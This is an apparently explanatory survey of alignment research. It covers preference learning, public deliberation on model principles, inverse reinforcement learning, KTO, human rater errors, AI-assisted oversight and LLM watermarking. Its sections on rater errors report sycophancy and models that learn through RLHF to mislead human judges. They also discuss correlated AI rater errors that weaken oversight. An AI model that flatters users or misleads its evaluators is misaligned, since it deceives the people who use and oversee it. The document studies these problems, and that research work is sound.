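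Several later methods use the same idea. Online IPO has a model play against itself, and MTPO extends the game to conversations with several turns. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a step that makes self-play more stable, and reports tests on large language models. Most of Munos's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, but their paper does not report using the method in a released model. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues names no released model trained with any of these later methods either.

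A developer can also keep several reward models instead of one. A 2025 method from Halpern and colleagues fits a small set of models whose combined choices match the split among raters. In the 60–40 example, each group could have its own model. The developer could then show users both answers or let them choose which group's preferences to follow.

### Asking the public

Two experiments had members of the public work on shared statements or principles instead of rating a chatbot's answers.

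The first was the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted several statements for the group. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. The study involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. This is good evidence that a system can find wording that people with different views accept. But the researchers did not use the statements to train a chatbot, and people can agree on a statement that is false.

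The second experiment did train a model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, called the constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 American adults what the principles should be. Participants proposed 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers used the votes to select statements, then grouped and rewrote them by hand to form a constitution. The model trained on it showed less bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, on tests covering nine social categories, and did equally well on language and mathematics.

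*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The rewriting also gave the researchers some leeway in interpreting the public's votes. A good constitution helps only if the model follows it, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows each principle.

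In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025) and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They recommended other forms of participation, perhaps organised outside the technology industry. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Their views largely matched its Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI decided which of the disagreements to act on, and changed the document in response to some of them.

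## Cognitive science: inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

People can say what they want through votes, ratings and surveys. A machine can also try to infer it from what they do, as the robot does in an assistance game. The general method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. Engineers use it when copying people is not enough. A driving system that only imitated its teachers' steering might fail on an unfamiliar road, but one that had learned how they weigh speed against comfort could plan how to drive there.

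The early algorithms looked for the reward under which the person's behaviour outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. That works for an expert who makes no mistakes, but people forget things, give in to temptation and plan only a few steps ahead. A machine that assumed every action was intended would conclude that a woman who missed her train had wanted to miss it. To infer her goal correctly, it needs a model of how people make mistakes.

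### Boltzmann rationality

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which people tend to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The probability that a person chooses action a is proportional to the exponential of β ("beta") times the action's value to her. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose a cyclist can take three routes home, worth 3, 2 and 0 to her.

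| β | Route worth 3 | Route worth 2 | Route worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.01% |

The formula comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce. His 1959 theory of choice gives each option a positive weight and sets the chance of choosing it to its share of the total weight. Boltzmann rationality uses exp(β × value) as the weight. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that engineers use to fit reward models.

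A machine can use the formula in reverse to infer a person's goal from her choices, but this goes wrong when she repeats the same mistake. Suppose a woman passes a bakery on her way home and buys a doughnut ten days in a row, although waiting for dinner is worth 1 more to her. With β equal to 1, the formula gives her a 27% chance of buying one on any day, and about one chance in 500,000 of buying one on all ten. If the doughnut were worth 1 more than waiting, ten purchases in a row would have a 4% chance. A machine that started from even odds would therefore put the odds at 22,000 to 1 that she prefers the doughnut. The inference fails because the formula treats her mistakes as independent, when she is giving in to the same temptation every day.

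### The same behaviour, opposite goals

A better model of human error would help, but a machine cannot get one from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair of a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. The machine sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), which many different pairs can produce. For example, a chess player who usually plays well but sometimes blunders could want to win and plan imperfectly, or could want to make exactly the moves she makes, blunders included, and plan perfectly.

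| What she wants | How she turns wants into moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Fairly well, with some blunders |
| To lose | By choosing the moves that a fairly good player would choose in order to win |
| To make exactly the moves she makes, blunders included | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | She would make these moves whatever she wanted |

Watching more games does not help, because all five explanations still fit even if the machine knows what she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Whatever the machine does on her behalf, some reward that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

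When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner's input, turns a program for the first row into a program for the second, so the two have almost the same length. The programs for the last three rows are about as short as any can be. A program for any pair also produces her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and each of these three adds only a few lines to such a description.

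The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but they do not prove it. The result about opposite goals does not depend on this conjecture, though it does assume a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

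People often agree when they judge one another's goals, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would let a machine infer the rest. Asking the chess player whether she meant to blunder would not remove the need for these assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, and the machine would have to assume that she is trying to tell the truth.

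### Assuming biases or learning them

One reply is to take the assumptions from psychology. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had a machine infer a person's biases and preferences together. One of the biases was hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. In a simple version, people value a reward at its full worth divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose eating the doughnut is worth 6 on the day and skipping it is worth 10 the day after. A week ahead, the woman values the doughnut at 6/8 = 0.75 and skipping it at 10/9 = 1.11, so she plans to skip it. Outside the bakery, the values are 6/1 = 6 and 10/2 = 5, so she buys it.

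A machine with this model can explain both the plan and the purchase with a single set of preferences, but it still has to assume that the plan shows what she really wants. She might instead really want the doughnut and be too strict with herself when planning, and nothing in her behaviour would show which explanation is right.

The other reply is to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an early version and describe two assumptions, either of which makes this possible. One is that the person is close to Boltzmann-rational, so training can start from that model and adjust it. The other is that the person's goals are already given for some tasks, so the machine can learn from those tasks how she plans. Learning the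 biases had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the network planning less reliably than an exact calculation.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) removed that difficulty by giving the machine an exact model of each simulated person's bias. They tested eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. For every kind except loss aversion, some degree of irrationality revealed more about the person's goal than perfect rationality did.

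In one example, a person on a small grid can reach a reward worth 4 by going round a hole, while a second reward lies closer. A rational person always goes for the 4, so the machine can't tell whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes for the nearer reward if it is worth anything, so the machine can tell the difference. Random error can also reveal how strong a preference is. With β equal to 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 1 chooses tea 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 5 chooses it more than 99% of the time. If they were perfectly rational, both would choose tea every time.

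The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible goals. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved in one of two ways depending on the goal, so the machine could rule out about half of the goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the goal, so the machine learned almost nothing about which goal the driver had.

The advantage disappears when the machine uses the wrong model. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. A roughly correct model was often much better than the Boltzmann assumption. For example, a machine that correctly modelled a person as short-sighted did better even when it used the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

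All these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, checking an inference about a real person would require knowing her true goal. Researchers could learn that goal only by making assumptions about how her behaviour and answers relate to it. The experiments show that good models of bias would be valuable, but they cannot show that anyone has such a model for real people.

### Do language models know how people err?

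Language models learn about people from a huge amount of writing, so they might have picked up a realistic model of human error without anyone designing it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, using 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They compared each model's predictions with people's actual choices and with the rational choice, which they defined as the gamble with the higher average payout.

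People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rational choice, where 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choice and only 0.61 with what people did. Without step-by-step reasoning, models' predictions were less rational but still matched people's choices poorly, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to the human choices.

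In a second test, the models saw what someone had chosen and judged how much she liked one of the items. For example, a person who chooses one sweet over two others probably likes it a lot. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that other people are rational. A model can therefore seem to understand people while sharing this mistaken assumption, and raters in RLHF may reward it for doing so.

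Those models date from 2024. In December 2025 The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reported a new study with a similar result, but a newspaper summary is weak evidence. Most other work on newer models examines their own choices. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) also found that models' decisions generally fit expected utility, the standard economic theory of rational choice. Liu and colleagues had obtained similar results whether a model predicted people's choices or made its own, so these findings are indirect evidence that the error persists in newer models.

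Models are less consistently rational when shopping. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure, for example as a treat, as when it suggested a routine purchase. People shift in the same direction, and Sun and colleagues tested a theory that they do so because they pay more attention to quality and less to price. Only 26% of the model and prompt combinations they could analyse showed both changes. A model's choices can therefore resemble a person's without the same process behind them, and its own behaviour is a poor guide to how people err. The models of 2026 probably still overestimate human rationality, but this has not been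 established, because none of these newer experiments repeats the test of predicting people's choices.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

Engineers also use a training method that draws on psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. In their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than equal gains. A typical person in their experiments valued a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. Winning $100 then has a value of about 58 and losing $100 about −129, so a bet with an even chance of either is unattractive.

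Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used the theory to design Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, or KTO. It learns from single answers that somebody has marked good or bad, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down, so developers need no pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training reduces this loss:

Loss for a good answer = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

Loss for a bad answer = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

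- r is the logarithm of how many times likelier the model is to give the answer than it was before this training.
- z is the reference point, the average of r over the answers that the model now gives.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and is unrelated to the β of Boltzmann rationality.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good and bad answers.

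If an answer has become ten times more likely, r is 2.3. With z at 0, β at 0.1 and both weights at 1, the loss is 0.44 if the answer is good and 0.56 if it is bad. Training therefore makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, but an example has little effect once r is far from z in either direction.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. KTO did as well or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, although the difference was not significant in one of the two model families. KTO still did better than DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code.

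It is less clear that KTO works because of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of the loss at a time and measured the percentage of correct answers on two benchmarks:

| Version | GSM8K (mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that flattens only for gains | 42.5 | 43.2 |
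| KTO with a straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers weighted twice as heavily | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The reference point and the S-shaped curve both help, but loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, does not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains KTO by loss aversion but gives both weights a default of 1, as Ethayarajh and colleagues do. Weighting bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, which is close to the human figure of 2.25, made the model much worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers the same total weight as bad ones or up to 50% more, though they suggest that giving bad answers more weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxic answers. They also left out the part of prospect theory that describes how people misjudge probabilities, because raters never see a model's probabilities. Raters also never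 see r, the quantity that KTO treats as a gain or loss.

The S-shaped curve may help for a reason unrelated to psychology, which is that it makes training largely ignore examples that may be mislabelled. Real feedback contains many mistakes, and an answer labelled good may be one of them if the model gives it a very low probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, alongside the idea that KTO comes closer to what people value. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Prospect theory led KTO's designers to a useful formula, but the experiments support the formula more than they support the theory.

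### Are preferences the right target?

All these methods try to learn preferences more accurately. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. They call the standard approach "preferentist", and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists its three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that fitting AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

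The example of the woman at the bakery shows why somebody might reject the first assumption. Her preferences conflict, and we can't tell from a list of them which she would stand by or why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may have no common scale, so that no single score can represent them. They propose instead to hold an AI system to standards that suit its role, such as general assistant, and to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that the right rules are those that people could agree on.

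*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, also rejects preferentism but disputes the contractualist remedy, because an agreement may endorse harmful values if the people negotiating it hold them. It proposes setting a non-negotiable minimum standard first, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people actually have. But somebody has to set that minimum, and contractualism appeals to its supporters partly because it stops one party from imposing its view on the rest.

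Negotiation is also slow, and a chatbot cannot bring together the people affected before each reply. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use faster, less demanding methods to approximate what people would agree on, and cites evidence that people do this when a decision affects others.

Preferences remain a reasonable guide for many ordinary tasks. If most people find one summary clearer than another, a developer can choose it without a theory of value. Even Armstrong and Mindermann call inferring preferences from choices an "often acceptable approximation". The critique is stronger where people would later regret what they chose, or where one person's choice harms another.

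Negotiated standards would still require human judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a particular answer meets them. UK AISI's cognitive science agenda sets aside the dispute over values by assuming that each output has a true quality that could in theory be known, and focuses on the errors raters make in judging that quality.

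## Errors of human raters and ways to reduce them

Adding raters cancels out chance errors but not a misconception they all share. If each of 101 independent raters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that voting can also make bad judgements worse. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

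Most sets of questions produce both kinds of error. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. A single rater scores 62%, and a majority vote of 101 raters scores about 80%. More raters would not help, because the majority already gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five ratings was right 80.6% of the time. A majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time if each rater had independently had a 75% chance of being right on every sentence, but the raters tended to get the same sentences wrong.

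Psychologists have documented many causes of errors that people share. Voudouris and colleagues mention that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, and that seeing a number beforehand can skew people's estimates. They add that researchers have rarely applied this work to how people rate open-ended text.

### The programme that Irving and Askell proposed

In 2019, language models could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Psychologists could then test whether people judge debates well enough, without waiting for better models. The experimenters would need questions that the debaters knew more about than the judge, with known answers and plausible wrong answers. The judge would have to be able to check some facts but must not be able to spot a liar by tone of voice or hesitation.

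Two informal trials showed how hard this is. In one, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result because a judge could have exposed the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. Making up details that quickly is hard for a person but might be easy for an AI system. In the other trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let the judge of a second expert debate ask questions throughout.

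Researchers have carried out part of the programme. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates and the reading experiments by Michael and colleagues both used human debaters, but later teams mostly used language models. These experiments mainly show how well people judge without special training. Irving and Askell also hoped to find or train "superjudges", like the amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals, and to learn whether a good judge in one field is also good in another. Those questions remain largely open. UK AISI has also asked for human trials of prover-estimator debate, and for a new test of whether cross-examination helps human judges. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, still describe the psychology of the judgements used in training as "strikingly under-examined".

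### How rater errors reach the model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five chatbots tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the features that best predicted a rater's choice. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

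*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model before and after RLHF on reading-comprehension and programming questions, with skilled people judging the answers. For a fair comparison, the researchers counted mistaken approvals only on questions that both versions got wrong. The judges approved wrong answers more often when they came from the model after RLHF.

Those models are now old. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, re-examined human comparisons and separated justified agreement from sycophancy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one.

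| Dataset | Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crdworkers choosing the more helpful answer | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters often preferred responses that agreed with the user when the user was right, which is not an error. When the user was wrong about a moral question, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred disagreement. Raters' preference for agreement with a mistaken user therefore depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do, and developers can change both.

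These figures weaken the claim that raters generally teach models to flatter, but they do not refute it. They measure the raters' comparisons, not what a model learns from them, and training can amplify a weak preference. A model trained mainly on examples in which the user is right might also learn to agree with users who are wrong.

Sycophancy also has other sources. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Better raters would not directly remove that effect.

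### Confidence, discussion and time

Giving more weight to more confident raters can improve group judgements, but only if more confident raters are also more accurate. If errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time then counts for slightly more than five who are right 60% of the time.

In 2010 Bahrami and colleagues had pairs of people look for a faint target in brief images. Pairs who could tell each other how sure they were did better than their better member did alone, provided the two were about equally good at the task. In 2018 Navajas and colleagues asked a large crowd general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. Averaging the answers that a few small groups agreed on after discussion gave better estimates than averaging many more individual answers. UK AISI cites both studies,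 but lists as open questions whether either method would improve alignment.

Confidence may be a worse guide when people judge AI output, because a persuasive wrong answer can make a rater feel sure. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They measured the group's confidence by how much the raters agreed. Agreement was higher on an item the group got right than on one it got wrong in about 64% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

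The evidence on whether discussion reduces raters' errors is mixed. Irving and Askell cite a study in which text labels improved when people who disagreed discussed the text and could change their answers. But in the debate study by Carro and colleagues, discussion among judges did not help. People can pool what they know through discussion, but they may also spread an error that nobody in the group can correct.

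Giving raters more time has not reliably helped so far. Shi and colleagues found that people sometimes took much longer without becoming more accurate. Extra time also means fewer ratings for the same money. Practice looks more promising. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, although weaker raters may also have dropped out.

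### Help from AI

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested two ways of using AI to improve ratings. The first combines separate human and AI judgements:

1. An AI fact-checker searches the web and judges a sentence 50 times.
2. The most common verdict becomes its rating, and the share of valid attempts that gave this verdict becomes its confidence.
3. If the confidence is above 62%, the AI's rating stands. Otherwise, a majority of human raters decides.

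People decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences. They were right on 71.3% of those, while the AI was right on 60.5%, so the combination beat the AI alone even though people were less accurate than the AI overall.

Later studies extended the approach to harder and more varied tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. Shi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on the safety-related items described above.

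| Study | People alone (majority) | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% (Sonnet) | On average, 0.3 points below the better of the two |

The gain shrank to almost nothing on the broader tasks, mainly because the AI's confidence poorly predicted when people would do better. Rishub Jain led all three projects, so they are not independent, but the two later ones reported disappointing results for his own approach.

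The second method is to show the rater the AI's work. Its main danger is over-reliance, in which people follow the AI when it is wrong. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdict, accuracy rose if the AI was right but fell if it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%. But once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

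OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is a model trained to point out bugs in code written by AI. With a critic, the rater checks reported mistakes instead of having to find them. According to Shi and colleagues, individuals performed better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than the model alone. Jain and colleagues add that critics that report more real problems also tend to report more that don't exist.

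Shi and colleagues tried to prevent over-reliance by showing raters three possible answers from a Sonnet model in random order, each with a short reason, and hiding the model's confidence. Overall accuracy was 61.7%, about the same as the 62.5% for people working alone. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 20.6% of the time with the help and 36.7% without it. The help made people's errors more like the model's, which makes them less useful as overseers. Shi and colleagues cannot confirm that they assigned people to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

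Splitting a task into parts also has limits. In Xu and colleagues' study, people answered the parts the AI was least sure about. This raised accuracy on fact-finding and long documents but not on detecting deception, perhaps because the parts were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive.

### When AI models supply the ratings

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, and the models are often more accurate than people recruited online. But a less accurate human rater can help by making different mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for human and model errors. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would score 78% to 79% with a person and a model but only 75% with the two models. Nobody has yet built a selector that comes close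 to these figures. Because models tend to share errors, an AI rater may miss more of the errors made by the model it is rating.

AI raters also depend on human judgement, because people write their instructions, and a well-meant instruction can introduce a bias that no individual rater had. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the scores of an AI judge. When the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

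Jain and colleagues argue that people will also have to train and check the AI raters, and say what they want in situations that no model has seen. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some of these judgements will be hard even for experts. One example is judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions does not help if experts disagree about the answers.

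Cognitive science can help researchers decide which cases people should see and what to show them. Sending people only the cases on which the AI is unsure misses its confident mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and people would not have decided about 125 of those because the AI's confidence was above the cut-off. Shi and colleagues recommend testing assistance on confident mistakes, and asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. Earlier experiments found that committing to an answer first can reduce over-reliance.

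People may also have to audit AI agents' actions, nearly all of which will be harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and an auditor catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. She will raise about 55 false alarms for every harmful action she catches, and will find it hard to stay alert. Psychologists have studied related problems in aircraft cockpits, where people sometimes follow an automated recommendation instead of their own correct judgement. UK AISI has asked for trials with human auditors to find out which procedures and AI tools help them catch rare failures.

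## Cryptography: watermarks, and limits on inspecting a model

Cryptographers study signals that nobody can recognise without a secret key or an infeasible amount of computation, even with all the evidence. Their methods can help people watermark a model's text, and also show how much an auditor inspecting a model might miss.

### How cryptographers reason

A cryptographer first specifies what the adversary can do. The adversary can usually run any polynomial-time algorithm, though interactive proofs protect a verifier even from a prover with unlimited computation. The cryptographer then assumes that some problem is too hard for the adversary to solve. The most basic assumption is that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes appears to be one, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their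 product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

The last step is a reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve the hard problem. A pseudorandom function, for example, turns a secret key and an input into a number that looks random. To test one, an adversary sends inputs of her choice, receives either the function's outputs or truly random numbers, and guesses which she received. Lecture notes from MIT call the function secure if her probability of guessing "function" differs between the two cases by at most 2^-λ, where λ ("lambda") is the security parameter. With λ at 128, that limit is about 3 × 10^-39.

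Suppose a company's chatbot chooses words using such a function instead of random numbers, and a student claims he can tell the difference. The adversary could use him to win her game by generating text with the numbers she received and showing it to him. If the numbers were random, the text would be ordinary chatbot text. Otherwise, it would be the altered chatbot's text. A student who could tell them apart would therefore break the pseudorandom function. Cryptographers can build these functions from any one-way function, so he would also refute the assumption that the one used here was hard to reverse.

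Such a proof holds only against the adversary described in the definition. *Watermarking LLMs*, a research project's web page, argues that a watermark should withstand someone who knows the algorithm, can query the system, and tries to remove or forge the mark.

### Aaronson's watermark

A watermark is a statistical signal in generated text that a key holder can detect. Scott Aaronson, the complexity theorist whose work on agreement Nayebi extended, developed one while on leave at OpenAI. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, explained that it leaves the neural network alone and changes only how the system picks each token from the probabilities that the network produces:

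1. The network gives each candidate token a probability p.
2. A pseudorandom function takes the secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate, and returns a number r between 0 and 1.
3. The system emits the candidate with the largest r^(1/p).

Suppose there are two candidates:

| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The system emits the second token, although the network gave it a lower probability. But over all possible values of r, the first token scores higher 70% of the time. For any score s between 0 and 1, the second token scores less than s when its r is below s^0.3, which has a probability of s^0.3. The probability density of the first token's score at s is 0.7 × s^-0.3. Multiplying the two gives 0.7 for every s, so the total chance that the first token scores higher is 0.7. The same calculation works for any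 number of candidates, because their probabilities add up to 1.

To test a text, the key holder recomputes r for every token. These values average 0.5 in text written without the key and more in watermarked text, because a token with a high r is more likely to be chosen. A chosen token with probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p), which is 0.59 for the first token above and 0.77 for the second. Over many such choices, the average is 0.64.

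Predictable text carries little or no signal. If p is 1, the scheme picks the token whatever its r is, and the average stays at 0.5. No watermark of this kind can mark a list of the first hundred prime numbers, because the model has no choice about what to write. To get an average three standard errors above 0.5, the key holder would need about 37 tokens if every token offered the 70–30 choice above, and about 3,700 if only one in ten did and the rest were certain. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for OpenAI's prototype.

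The mark survives light editing because r depends only on nearby tokens. If r depends on the candidate token and the three before it, replacing one token changes at most four values of r, so replacing 20 tokens in a 400-token text leaves at least 320 values intact. But paraphrasing the whole text with another AI model removes the mark.

OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the database later. Aaronson objected that answering a query might reveal how other people had used the model, and that a match would prove little when the text was something anyone might have written.

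OpenAI never deployed the watermark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in late 2025, Aaronson says the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor.

### Undetectable watermarks

Aaronson's scheme has a weakness that a user could notice by repeating a prompt. If she asks a chatbot a thousand times to say heads or tails, an ordinary model might give each answer about half the time. But if the preceding tokens are the same every time, so are the values of r, and the watermarked model always gives the same answer. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) point out in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that the output looks unchanged only as long as no two texts share a passage of a certain length.

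They designed a watermark with three guarantees:

- **Undetectability.** Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even after many questions of the user's choice.
- **Completeness.** With the key, a detector can recognise a response, or an unbroken part of one, if producing it took enough randomness.
- **Soundness.** Text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector.

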